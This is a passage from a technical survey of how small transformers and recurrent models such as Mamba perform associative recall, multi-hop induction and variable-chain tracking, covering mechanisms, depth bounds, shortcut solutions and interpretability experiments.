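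Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba does perform induction, since it first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the value. By the first test alone, they would have classed it as a model that skips the intermediate step. Their conclusion depends on a definition of induction broad enough to cover both a pair of attention layers and a convolution followed by a state update, but it explains why one Mamba layer is enough. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba got 96% of answers right and a two-layer Mamba got 91%, while one-layer attention failed.

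Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, reached a similar account by working out the algebra of a simplified Mamba. Let $x_t$ be the vector for the token at position $t$. The convolution makes the previous token available too, so the model can add to its state, a matrix $H$, the product of the two:

$$H_t = H_{t-1} + x_t\, x_{t-1}^\top$$

This files each token under the one before it. To answer a query, the model multiplies the state by the current token:

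$$y_t = H_t\, x_t = \sum_{\tau \le t} x_\tau \, \langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$$

If different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the inner product $\langle x_{\tau-1}, x_t \rangle$ is 1 where the earlier token was C and 0 everywhere else, so only the 3 remains in the sum. Without the convolution, this simplified model would store each token with itself as the key, and the query C could retrieve only C.

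When Koren and colleagues trained such a model on the many-query task, its weights had almost exactly this structure. Their simplified block recalled nearly perfectly with a two-token convolution and failed completely without it.

Perpendicular vectors for every token would require a width as large as the vocabulary. A trained model instead squeezes the vectors into fewer dimensions, where they overlap slightly, and the overlaps add noise to the answer. For $F$ pairs, a vocabulary of $V$, a width of $D$ and $N$ state entries per channel, Koren and colleagues estimate the chance of recalling a single query as

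$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F + N}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and $N = 16$, this gives 97% at width 64 and 61% at width 32. The narrower model follows the same steps but has more noise, so a large difference in score need not mean a difference in mechanism. The derivation covers only the linear simplification. Full Mamba models followed a curve of the same shape, but Koren and colleagues had to fit one constant to the data.

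### When the key and value are not neighbours

In ordinary associative recall, the value always comes directly after its key, so a model can pair them by position alone. In language, the distance between related words usually varies. Arora and colleagues give the example "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the next word should be "John". A rule that linked each food to the word two places before it would fail on "John decided to have chicken".

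They therefore designed Associative Treecall, in which a randomly generated grammar produces the text. The last symbol that each grammar rule produces is the "parent" of the others. Suppose that one rule turns S into `b T f` and another turns T into `c d a`. The resulting text is

`b c d a f`

Here a is the parent of c and d, and f is the parent of b and a. The model receives the text followed by one of its symbols and has to output that symbol's parent. The parent of d comes one position after d, but the parent of b comes four positions after b, so the model can't always find the parent by looking a fixed distance ahead.

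Arora and colleagues used a grammar with 20 symbols and rules that each produced up to five symbols. Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the variable distances to be hard for designs like Mamba's. The restoration test gave much the same pattern as before. Attention and Based recovered mainly at the value, as did BaseConv this time, while the other architectures recovered at the key or the query.

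Removing the short convolutions had a different effect here than on ordinary recall. Mamba still learned the task, though less well, scoring 93.4% at width 256, compared with 92.2% for Based. It also recovered mainly at the value. Mamba had learned two-layer induction, in which one layer moves the key to the value's position and the next retrieves the value. Mamba can therefore learn this mechanism, but it did so only on this task and only without the convolutions, which usually do the first step.

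Scores on Associative Treecall are harder to interpret than scores on ordinary recall. The grammar makes some parents more likely than others, so models still scored well above zero after the key was corrupted. One-layer attention, which fails at ordinary recall, got 75% of answers right. Arora and colleagues also asked models for a symbol's last sibling, which seems to require an extra step through the parent. Almost every model scored above 80%, even with one layer. They suspect the scores were high because the grammar often fixes the siblings in advance and a symbol sometimes counts as its own last sibling.

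### How training settings change the score

A low score may mean that an architecture can't perform the lookup, or only that training didn't produce a model that does. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, used more than 3,000 training runs, mostly on the many-query task, to separate these explanations. Transformers did well over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window. A coarse search, such as the four rates tried per model in *Zoology*, can miss that window. With a finer search, Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

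Whether a model grows in width or depth also matters. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested two Mamba models, each with 150 million parameters, on copying a whole string. The one with 24 layers of width 1,024 copied 16% correctly, while the one with 12 layers of width 1,408 copied everything. On associative recall, attention benefited from depth instead. One-layer models stayed at about 2% accuracy regardless of width, while even the narrowest two-layer model solved the task. Adding a convolution to the keys of the one-layer model raised its accuracy to 99%, much as shifted keys had done for Olsson and colleagues. Adding one only to the queries made no difference.

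One of Okpekpe and Orvieto's results conflicts with the account of Mamba's convolution. Their one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it, and they credit the state space component with its success. Arora and colleagues had found almost no recall without the convolution. Learning rates may not explain the whole disagreement, since Arora and colleagues had searched a wide range of them in their main comparison. Okpekpe and Orvieto also asked for several values per sequence and trained for 50 passes over the data, whereas Arora and colleagues asked for one value and trained for 16 passes.

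*Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026), a September preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares one-layer models by changing one component at a time. Each model had a state of 1,024 numbers and had to recall values from 32 pairs. At a shared learning rate, adding a short convolution raised accuracy from 52% to 98% for Gated DeltaNet, a variant of DeltaNet, and from 15% to 59% for Mamba-2, Mamba's successor.

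After Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rates, Gated DeltaNet reached 87% without the convolution and 99.9% with it, so most of the convolution's apparent benefit came from the choice of learning rate. Mamba-2 without the convolution never got above 17%. The Gated DeltaNet result thus supports Okpekpe and Orvieto, while the Mamba-2 result supports Arora and colleagues. The Mamba-2 result is less certain because Boesch and Wee used their own version of the model, which trained less well than the official one.

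They also checked that their models were reading the pairs. After training, they reassigned the values to different keys and counted how often the model still gave the old value. For Gated DeltaNet with a convolution, this happened 4% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, so the model had followed the new pairings.

In a harder test, Boesch and Wee placed distractors between the pairs and the query. Two-layer versions of the models scored at chance with only four pairs, even in sequences of 64 tokens, while two-layer attention scored 100%. The fixed-size state alone does not explain this failure, because the same architecture reached 100% in some runs when they varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training. Seven of ten runs with varied distance scored above 80%, compared with one of ten when the distance stayed fixed and the model received feedback on more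 queries. At 512 tokens, all six runs succeeded when the distance increased only while the model was keeping up, whereas all six failed when it increased gradually on a fixed schedule.

Random variation between runs can mislead in the same way. Boesch and Wee's first three runs suggested that letting the state fade over time lowered DeltaNet's recall by 32 percentage points. After twenty runs, average recall was 56% without fading and 52% with it, a difference well within chance variation. (The preprint's closing discussion still cites the 32 points.) Individual runs without fading ranged from 9% to 93%, so an average over a few of them is weak evidence of what the architecture can do.

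### Whether the mechanism predicts generalisation

Arora and colleagues hoped that finding the right mechanism in a model would show it had learned a robust solution. They tested this on Associative Treecall by training on 80% of the possible query–answer pairs and keeping the rest for a final test. Attention at width 256 scored 96% on familiar pairs and 68% on new ones. H3 did poorly on familiar pairs but generalised surprisingly well, beating Mamba on new pairs at three of the five widths. BaseConv used induction on familiar pairs but much less on new ones, where it did badly.

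Most architectures used the same mechanism on new pairs as on familiar ones, and induction did not generalise better than direct retrieval. The restoration test can thus distinguish models with similar accuracy, but it does not replace a test on unfamiliar material. Arora and colleagues likewise regard accuracy as necessary for interpreting their results. They studied only small models on synthetic tasks and leave open whether the same differences appear in models trained on real text.

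## Chained lookups and the depth they require

Repeated random tokens and associative recall each require a single lookup. Measuring how many dependent lookups a model can perform before it answers requires a task in which each lookup starts from the result of the last. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, introduced one called k-hop induction, where k is the number of lookups, or hops. Each extra layer can double the number of hops a transformer can perform, so it can use far fewer layers than one per hop.

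### Following a chain through a string

Their example is a string of twelve letters:

`b a e b c a b e b d e a`

The first hop is ordinary induction. It starts at the final a, goes back to the most recent earlier a, at position 6, and moves one place right to the b at position 7, so one hop gives b. The second hop starts from position 7. The most recent earlier b is at position 4, and the next letter is c, so two hops give c. The three-hop answer is undefined because there is no c before position 5.

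The model has to track both the position where the first hop ended and the letter there. A model that kept only the letter b and searched back from the end of the string would find the later b at position 9 and output d.

In symbols, let $x_i$ be the letter at position $i$. One hop from $i$ leads to

$$\text{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : x_{j-1} = x_i \,\}$$

and $k$ hops lead to $\text{find}^k(i) = \text{find}^1(\text{find}^{k-1}(i))$. The answer is the letter at that position. Every position in the string starts a chain of its own, and a transformer can follow all of these chains at the same time.

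### Doubling the length of a jump

The obvious method uses the first two layers for ordinary induction and one more layer for each additional hop, so k hops take k + 1 layers.

Pointer doubling is faster. After the second layer, every position holds a pointer to its one-hop destination. In the example, the e at position 11 points to position 9, position 9 to 8, position 8 to 4, and position 4 to 2. In the third layer, each position reads the pointer held at its destination, which gives its two-hop destination. Position 11 reads from position 9 and gets a pointer to 8, while position 8 reads from position 4 and gets a pointer to 2.

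In the fourth layer, position 11 reads from position 8, its two-hop destination. Position 8's two-hop pointer leads to position 2, which holds an a. Position 11 has its four-hop answer after four layers, while the obvious method would need five. For 16 hops, doubling takes six layers and the obvious method takes 17.

The general rule is

$$\text{find}^{2j}(i) = \text{find}^{j}(\text{find}^{j}(i))$$

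Two layers reach one hop, and each further layer doubles the reach, so $L$ layers reach $2^{L-2}$ hops. If the number of hops $k$ is not a power of two, the model can combine pointers of different lengths. For three hops, a position reads the one-hop pointer at its two-hop destination. This read needs a fourth layer because two-hop pointers exist only after the third. Following $k$ hops by doubling therefore takes $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil + 2$ layers.

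Sanford and colleagues prove that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough with one head per layer, a fixed width and precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the string. The two formulas agree when k is a power of two, and otherwise this one is smaller by one layer.

The published proof does not seem to support the smaller depth. The step that combines pointers adds too few hops, so for k = 3 the three-layer construction returns the two-hop answer. Another construction might still achieve that depth. The error in the proof affects how well the theory fits the experiment, but not the main conclusion that the required depth grows with the logarithm of k.

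### The depth that trained models needed

To see whether models find such a solution in training, Sanford and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with two to six layers. The main set had four heads per layer and a width of 128, and a second set had eight heads per layer and a width of 256. The models had about 0.4 to 4.8 million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop.

Each input had 100 tokens. The first gave k, a random number from 0 to 16, and the rest were random letters from an alphabet of four. No letter appeared twice in a row, since one hop from the second copy would lead back to itself and the chain would be stuck there. Training lasted 100,000 steps, each with 32 new sequences. The test used 100 sequences for each k and counted errors only at positions where the answer existed.

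That last choice matters for long chains. A hop in these sequences moves back three places on average, so 16 hops cover about 48 of the 99 letters. About half of the positions therefore have no 16-hop answer, and a model could have raised its score by learning to recognise those positions.

The table compares the results of the narrower models with the two formulas.

| Layers | Hops that doubling reaches | Hops that the published formula allows | Hops up to which trained models did well |
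|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 16 | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

Sanford and colleagues write that the threshold matches their formula, and in an appendix they call the match exact, but their results fit the rounded-up version better. Under the formula, five layers should be enough for 15 hops, but the five-layer model did well only up to 8. The three-layer model should have handled three hops, yet its error was below 1% for one and two hops and rose quickly after that. The two-layer model got at least 10% of answers wrong on everything beyond a single hop.

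Beyond these limits, accuracy stayed above chance. The four-layer model got 39% of the 16-hop answers right, compared with 25% for a random choice among four letters. Sanford and colleagues suspect that the model inferred some answers without following the chain, which is easier when there are few letters and the model's width exceeds the sequence length. A partial score on a long chain is therefore poor evidence that the model completed any particular number of hops.

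The wider models did better at each depth. Doubling the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer, so a five-layer wide model performed about as well as a six-layer narrow one. The wide model had 4.0 million parameters and the narrow one had 1.2 million, so adding layers takes far fewer parameters to gain the same number of hops. The number of hops still roughly doubled with each layer. The largest k for a given depth therefore also depends on the rest of the model, though it's unclear whether width or head count helped, because they changed together.

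All of these tests used sequences like those in training. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) found in *Positional Attention* that standard transformers did poorly on induction tasks when the test data differed from the training data, so a model that succeeds on familiar sequences may not have learned a general rule.

### What the heads attended to

To double a pointer, a position must attend to the place the pointer leads to. If the model uses doubling, the heads in layers 2 to 6 should therefore attend to positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away, respectively. The 1 appears twice because the second layer finds the one-hop destination and the third layer reads the pointer there. The last layer completes 16 hops by reading an eight-hop pointer at a position eight hops away.

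Sanford and colleagues examined their six-layer model on a 16-hop input and found nearly this pattern. A head in the first layer attended to the preceding letter. The heads they selected in the next five layers attended to positions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. Only the 3 differs from the prediction, and each layer had other heads that could have supplied the missing step.

They then scored every head by how closely its attention matched the destinations reached after each number of hops, averaged over ten inputs. On four-hop inputs, the four-layer model had heads that matched one hop in layers 2 and 3 and two hops in layer 4, as doubling requires. On 16-hop inputs, a head in layer 2 of the same model still matched one hop, but no head in a later layer matched any number of hops well.

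Some heads also attended to different positions depending on the task. One head in the last layer of the six-layer model attended to positions 1, 3, 5 or 7 hops away, based on k, the number at the start of the input. The model had evidently learned to use k to choose its jumps, rather than learning a fixed procedure for each head.

Attention to the position eight hops back is stronger evidence than an ordinary attention pattern. The distance to that position varies between sequences, so a head can attend to it reliably only if earlier layers have computed its location. But Sanford and colleagues did not ablate these heads or patch their outputs, so they did not confirm that the model's answers depend on them.

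The amount of training data also affected which method the models learned. With 3,000 training sequences, reused throughout, the models did almost as well as with an unlimited supply. With 1,000, most of them overfitted, but the six-layer model still did much better at three hops than the four-layer one. It had heads that took one hop in each of layers 4, 5 and 6. The four-layer model had only two such layers, and it did fairly well at two hops and badly at three. Neither model had learned doubling. A network deep enough for doubling can therefore still learn the slower method of taking one hop per layer, so we cannot infer its method from its depth alone.

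### Climbing a tree one step at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-layer transformer, with one head per layer, that also worked step by step. Its input listed the edges of a small binary tree in random order, followed by a goal node and the root. The model had to write out the path from the root to the goal, and did so correctly for 99.7% of unseen trees.

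The first layer joined the two ends of each edge. Later layers started at the goal and climbed towards the root, one edge per layer. The number of layers therefore limits how far the model can climb from the goal, but the model also built shorter stretches of path at other token positions and merged them in later layers. Brinkmann and colleagues supported this account with probes that read intermediate nodes from the residual stream. They also used interventions, including causal scrubbing, which gave the account causal support that the k-hop attention patterns lack.

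Doubling would also work on a tree, since a node that points to its grandparent can find its great-great-grandparent in one more step. The model may have climbed one node at a time instead because it had to output the whole path, including the nodes in between, whereas k-hop induction requires only the end of the chain.

### Whether the depth is necessary

Doubling shows that logarithmic depth is enough. Sanford and colleagues argue that a transformer can't use less, relying on a conjecture from parallel computing. The conjecture concerns many machines, each with too little memory to hold the whole input, that compute separately and exchange messages in rounds. Their input is a graph, either one cycle of N nodes or two cycles of N/2 nodes. According to the conjecture, the machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to log N to tell which it is. Computer scientists widely believe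 this, but nobody has proved it.

Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can simulate a transformer of limited width, using a fixed number of rounds per layer. A shallow transformer that could distinguish the graphs would therefore let the machines do so in too few rounds. The remaining step is to show that k-hop induction can distinguish the graphs.

To do this, they turn each edge of the graph into a short piece of text. An edge between nodes u and v becomes

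`* u + v u + v * _`

where the other symbols are fillers. If a later u starts the chain, the first hop leads to the second plus sign and the second hop leads to the first v. Starting from a later v, two hops lead to u. Two hops thus cross the edge in either direction.

For a graph with k edges, the full string lists all the edges k/2 times and ends with node 1. The repetition ensures that the next edge in the chain always appears further left. After k hops, the chain has crossed k/2 edges. This brings it back to node 1 if the graph has two cycles of k/2 nodes each, but only halfway round if the graph is a single cycle. The k-hop answer is therefore node 1 exactly when there are two cycles.

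If the conjecture holds, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log k, provided that the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than k. The string has about $4.5k^2$ tokens, so the argument only covers chains up to about the square root of the text's length. It also doesn't apply to the trained models, because their width of 128 was far larger than any k in the experiment. Their failures at lower depth are therefore consistent with the theory but don't test it.

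### Many heads in a single layer

A one-layer model without MLPs needs at least k heads for k hops, whatever its width and precision, so replacing depth with heads takes more heads as the number of hops grows. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) prove this in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*. Under Sanford and colleagues' earlier bound for a single hop, a large enough width could make up for having few heads.

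Their proof shows that a k-hop model can be made to compute parity, that is, whether the number of 1s among k bits is odd. For two hops, take two bits $x_0$ and $x_1$ and write the string

`a x0 b (1-x0) ? s ?`

where s is a if $x_1 = 0$ and b if $x_1 = 1$. With both bits equal to 1, this becomes

`a 1 b 0 ? b ?`

The first hop leads from the final question mark to b, and the second leads from b to 0. The answer 0 is correct because the number of 1s is even. In general, the answer is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

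Suppose that one head could do this. Its output is a weighted average, and the model answers 0 or 1 according to the difference between their logits. Multiplying this difference by the total weight, which is positive, leaves its sign unchanged. What remains is a sum with one term for each token, and each token depends on at most one of the two bits. The sum therefore has the form

$$S(x_0, x_1) = f(x_0) + g(x_1)$$

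The model is right only if S is at least 0 when the bits are equal and below 0 when they differ. (Ties count as an answer of 0.) But any sum of this form satisfies

$$S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0)$$

The left side would be at least 0 and the right side would be negative, so one head can't work.

The argument extends to k heads and k + 1 bits. When we multiply out the total weights of all the heads, each term is a product of k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit. Every term therefore leaves out at least one of the k + 1 bits. If we add up the results for all inputs, with a minus sign wherever the parity is odd, the terms cancel in pairs, so the total is zero, but a correct model would need a positive total.

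For 16 hops, a one-layer model would therefore need at least 16 heads, while doubling needs six layers with one head each. The one-layer model may need far more heads than this minimum. Rajaraman and colleagues note that in the known one-layer constructions, the number of heads grows exponentially with the number of hops, and they leave open whether fewer would suffice.

### Recurrent models and cheaper attention

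Doubling works only if every position can read from any earlier one. A recurrent model, including Mamba when it generates text, passes a state from left to right, but the chain runs from right to left. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent model needs at least k layers or a width that grows at least in proportion to $N/k^6$, where N is the length of the text. They also show that a one-layer transformer that can write intermediate tokens before it answers needs at least k of them, unless its heads, width and precision are large enough. That threshold also depends on $N/k^6$.

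These bounds don't rest on a conjecture, but they matter only for very long texts, since $k^6$ is already a million at k = 10. They also require a large vocabulary, and the proofs use one of about N/k symbols. With only four letters, a recurrent model can solve the task in a single pass. For each letter, it stores the answers for 0 to k − 1 hops from the position just after that letter's latest occurrence. When the letter comes up again, its k-hop answer is the stored answer for k − 1 hops. For k = 16, this takes only 4 × 16 = 64 stored letters. A recurrent model that solved the four-letter task would therefore not contradict the bounds, and researchers need a much larger alphabet to separate architectures with this task.

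A transformer can also do long-chain lookup efficiently without comparing every pair of tokens, because each hop needs one matching position and a good search can find it without examining the rest. In *Fast attention mechanisms*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) study a form of attention that sorts queries and keys into buckets, so that similar ones usually land together. Each query averages only the values in its own buckets, which takes much less computation on long texts. The paper proves that a number of layers proportional to log k is still enough for k hops.

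So far the support for this is mainly theoretical. Liu and colleagues tested only one hop, on sequences of 100 tokens with four letters. Because the bucket method doesn't allow ordinary gradient training, they trained a model with a version of standard attention and then converted it. The best two-layer model had an error rate of 0.1, much worse than the three-layer standard transformer's result on two hops.

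A model can also gain depth without gaining parameters. After the second layer, doubling repeats the same operation, so the layers could share their weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala et al., 2025) tested looped transformers, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. On chained induction, a looped model nearly matched an ordinary model with the same total number of layer applications, and it did much better than the same block applied once. The number of successive steps mattered more here than the number of separately trained layers, so a comparison between models should count how often each layer runs as well as how many layers there are.

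## Chains of variable assignments

A short computer program can contain the same kind of chain as a k-hop string. In `a = 1`, `b = a`, `c = b`, the value of `c` depends on `b`, which depends on `a`. A program can also change the value at each step and contain several chains. Researchers have used such programs to study which method a model learns first and whether that method still works on longer chains.

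### LEGO

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced a task whose name stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations. The model reads a line of clauses such as

`d = -c; b = -a; c = +b; a = +1`

and has to give the value of every variable, which is always 1 or −1. Only one clause contains a number, so a person would begin there with a = 1 and then work out b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1. The clauses come in random order, so the model has to find the next step by matching letters.

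The main experiments used 12 clauses and compared two 12-layer models, BERT and ALBERT. BERT is a 2018 Google model. ALBERT is a version of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, which makes it a looped transformer. In both models, each position can read from both earlier and later positions.

Every input had 12 clauses. During training, the models received feedback only on the first six variables in the chain, but they were tested on all 12. They therefore had to follow longer chains than they had learned to follow, but the input length stayed the same, so unfamiliar positions could not explain a failure.

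Starting from random weights, both models learned the first six variables. On the seventh, BERT did only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and still better than chance on the ninth. It could do the seventh as soon as it had learned the first six, which makes sense if it had learned a single step that it could repeat.

To look for such a loop, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer to read off the variables' values. The number of resolved variables grew fairly evenly from layer to layer in ALBERT, and less evenly in BERT. Varying the number of passes between 6 and 12 during training helped ALBERT resolve variables further along the chain. A BERT with about as few parameters as ALBERT couldn't learn the third variable, so ALBERT's smaller size does not explain its advantage. But a perfect loop with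 12 passes should have resolved all 12 variables, and ALBERT's accuracy dropped well before the twelfth.

### Association and manipulation

BERT learned faster and generalised much further along the chain when it started from its published weights, which come from training on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether this advantage came from having already learned the meanings of "=" and "−", but replacing these symbols with arbitrary ones made no difference.

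Zhang and colleagues then looked at the attention heads. To get b from `b = -a`, a model must bring the value of a from the clause that defines it, which may be anywhere in the text, and then move that value across the equals sign and flip it. They call the first step association and the second manipulation. Before any training on LEGO, the published BERT already had heads that attended to other copies of the same token, as association requires, and heads that attended to nearby tokens, as manipulation requires.

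To test whether these patterns caused the advantage, Zhang and colleagues took a BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to imitate the patterns, one for each. This training used only random tokens and no language. The model then learned LEGO much as the published BERT did and generalised far better than a BERT without this preparation. This is good evidence that the attention patterns help a model learn the task. It is weaker evidence that the finished model relies on those heads, because Zhang and colleagues did not test this by removing them after training.

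### Counting minus signs

When Zhang and colleagues gave feedback on all twelve variables, models with random initial weights learned the last variable before almost all the others, whereas a model that follows the chain should learn it last.

They suspected a shortcut. The last variable is easy to spot because it is the only one that appears once. If the clauses contain $m$ minus signs, its value is

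$$x_{\text{last}} = (-1)^m$$

In the example, d = 1 because d appears once and there are two minus signs. The order of the clauses doesn't matter, and the model can find d without the values of b and c. It can also work backwards from d to get c.

An extra branch would break this rule. After adding `e = -a`, the example has three minus signs, and both d and e appear once. The rule would give −1 for both, but d is still 1. Zhang and colleagues list several such variations, but they tested the shortcut in another way. They trained one set of models on the first five variables and the last, and another set on the first five only. The models that were also trained on the last variable did worse on the variables in between. The drop appeared at the sixth variable in BERT and at the seventh in ALBERT. Learning the last variable early evidently made it harder to learn the general method. The experiment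 doesn't show that the models counted minus signs, since any other quick way to find the last value could have had the same effect. Models with pretrained or imitated attention patterns did not learn the last variable early.

The shortcut works only because the order of sign changes doesn't matter. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version based on the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where order matters and so counting fails. This version was much harder, and no model generalised by more than one variable.

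In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) returned to the two-valued task with chains of four clauses. BERT scored about 50% on the fifth and sixth variables, while ALBERT generalised. They then examined small versions of both models, with six layers and one head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the clause before it in the chain. In BERT's later layers, all clauses attended to the same token in the first clause.

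The different depths that BERT and ALBERT needed also suggest that they use different methods. With enough heads, a two-layer BERT could give the fourth variable. ALBERT needed at least four layers for the fourth variable and six for good results on the fifth, which is roughly the depth it would need if it took one step per pass. Redman and colleagues regard the attention patterns as signs of a shortcut in BERT and a loop in ALBERT, but they note that causal tests are still missing. They also found that BERT had trouble recovering from its early training. When they trained the small models on a series of related tasks and gradually combined the tasks, ALBERT became about as accurate as if it had trained on the full task from the start, but BERT did not.

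### How an early rule can look like reasoning

LEGO in this form has one chain per input. Wu and colleagues used programs with several chains, so that their model had to identify the one containing the queried variable. Each program has 16 assignments and a final line such as `#f:`, which prompts the model for the value of f. The variables are single letters and the values are single digits. A variable can be set to another variable only if that one was assigned on an earlier line.

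The transformer had 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers with eight heads each, and it trained on 450,000 programs. The first of the three stages described earlier, with about 12% accuracy, ended after about 800 training steps. The second, with 56% accuracy, lasted until about step 14,000. In this stage, the model got more than 90% of answers right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2. Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same stages.

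A small program shows why the rule works so often:

```
a = 4
b = a
c = 7
d = b
e = c
f = d
```

The correct answer is 4 for a, b, d and f, and 7 for c and e. A model that always answers 4 gets one of the two variables one hop from their number right, one of the two variables two hops away, and the only variables three and four hops away. If all four chain lengths come up equally often, it scores (50 + 50 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 75%. It does best on the longest chains, which are supposed to be the hardest. The model of Wu and colleagues also did better on longer chains during its second stage.

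The short chain from c to e is a distractor, but it is too short to do much harm to the rule. A stronger design gives both chains the same length:

```
a = 4
c = 7
b = a
d = c
f = d
e = b
g = e
h = f
```

To answer a question about h, the model has to follow the chain from h to f, d, c and then 7. The first-line rule gives 4, which is wrong. Every question about one chain has a counterpart about the other, so any rule that ignores the variable in the question scores at most 50%.

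Simpler ways of generating programs had allowed models to succeed without following the chain, so Wu and colleagues made long distractors common by letting long chains grow faster. When a new line referred to an earlier variable, the chance of choosing a variable was proportional to the cube of its chain's length, so a chain of three was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This made the first-line rule insufficient, though it still gave the right answer often enough for the model to learn it first.

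*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) uses the balanced layout to test thirteen pretrained models from the Qwen3, Llama, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families. (LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.) All chains in a program have the same length, each starts with a noun, and the lines at each depth come in random order. With three chains, guessing among the three nouns gives 33% accuracy. The paper defines a model's reach as the longest chain it can follow with at least 80% accuracy. Reach is measured in steps, which makes models easier to compare.

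### Following a value through the network

Wu and colleagues patched the residual stream at one position and layer at a time to see how their trained model found its answers. In the last program, they might replace the activation at one point with the activation from a version where `c = 7` is changed to `c = 3`. If the answer then changes from 7 to 3, the value was passing through that point.

When the answer was not on the first two lines, the value mostly moved along the chain. It appeared on the right-hand side of successive lines between layers 6 and 9, and reached the variable in the question at layer 10. Patching single heads showed that one head in layer 6 accounted for most of the first hop, and three heads in layers 7 to 9 handled the second and third. One of these three, in layer 8, took part in both hops, so the model did not have a separate head for each hop. Three heads in layer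 11 then carried the value to the final position.

The trace was less complete for the longest chains. In programs with four hops, the signal disappeared after the second line. Several positions may have carried the value at once after that point. If so, changing only one of them would not change the answer.

When the answer was on line 1, the first layer usually copied the value directly to the final position. Patching it there changed the answer in more than 80% of these programs, both early in training and at the end, so the model had kept its first-line rule. The first layer seems to produce a provisional answer, which later layers override if the chain leads elsewhere. The corresponding rule for line 2 had disappeared. The same network can thus contain both a general mechanism and a shortcut, and a test in which most answers are on line 1 would mainly measure the shortcut.

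Wu and colleagues also found separate groups of directions in the residual stream for digits and for variable names. Exchanging only the ten digit directions between two programs changed the answer as expected 92% of the time, and exchanging the 26 name directions did so 87% of the time. However, the model does not seem to keep a full table of variables. At the end of each line, a linear classifier could recover at most 31% of the values assigned so far. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model moves the values it needs instead of storing the state of the whole program in one place.

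### More lines and more steps

A longer program may have more lines, more steps between the question and the answer, or both. Wu and colleagues tested their model on programs with 2 to 25 lines, and it stayed accurate as long as the answer was not on line 1. When the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, so the first-line rule worked only for programs about as long as those the model was trained on.

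They also tested chains of up to 13 hops, although the model had trained on no more than four. Accuracy stayed high unless the answer was on one of the first two lines. This suggests that the model had learned a general method, but the evidence is weaker if these programs still had only 16 assignments. A chain of 13 would then leave three lines for distractors, and the model would have at most four numbers to choose from. A good test of long chains has to add distractors as the chain grows.

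In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned LaMDA models, a family of Google language models, on chain-like programs of length 3 to 8 and tested them on lengths up to 19. The programs assigned true and false values with lines such as `if x == True: y = False`. Models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters were all nearly perfect on the lengths they were trained on, but the accuracy of all of them fell rapidly on longer programs.

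In a second experiment with more varied programs, the model handled additional lines well if the longest chain leading to the answer was no longer than in training. The number of dependent steps therefore measured difficulty better than the amount of text did. Each step in these programs could also change the value, whereas the programs of Wu and colleagues only copied it, which may partly explain the different results.

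LaMDA models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned to write out the intermediate values still failed on longer problems, mainly because of distractors. Models did much better when the prompt included a few examples with written steps. Theoretical work still uses LEGO to study this form of reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) adds the values to the text one at a time, so that each new value is only one step from the last.

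### Finding a name and counting places

Extra text can also cause errors when the number of steps stays the same. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, compared two tasks with one to four hops. Their letter task is a compact form of variable assignment. In

`c2 a5 gc ha bg`

the last pair points to the pair that begins with g, which points to the one that begins with c, so the answer is c2. In their number task, each number says how many places to go back. In

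`k m p 3 1 2`

the final 2 leads to the 3, and the 3 leads to k.

Each task had its own 12-layer transformer, with one head per layer, trained on inputs of 17 tokens. Adding irrelevant tokens at the beginning then made the inputs longer without changing the chain or the distances within it. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 tokens, while the number model barely generalised to longer inputs.

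To explain the difference, Urrutia and colleagues analysed heads with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. A head that follows the number $s$ from position $n$ can give position $j$ the score

$$\cos\big((n - j - s)\,\theta\big)$$

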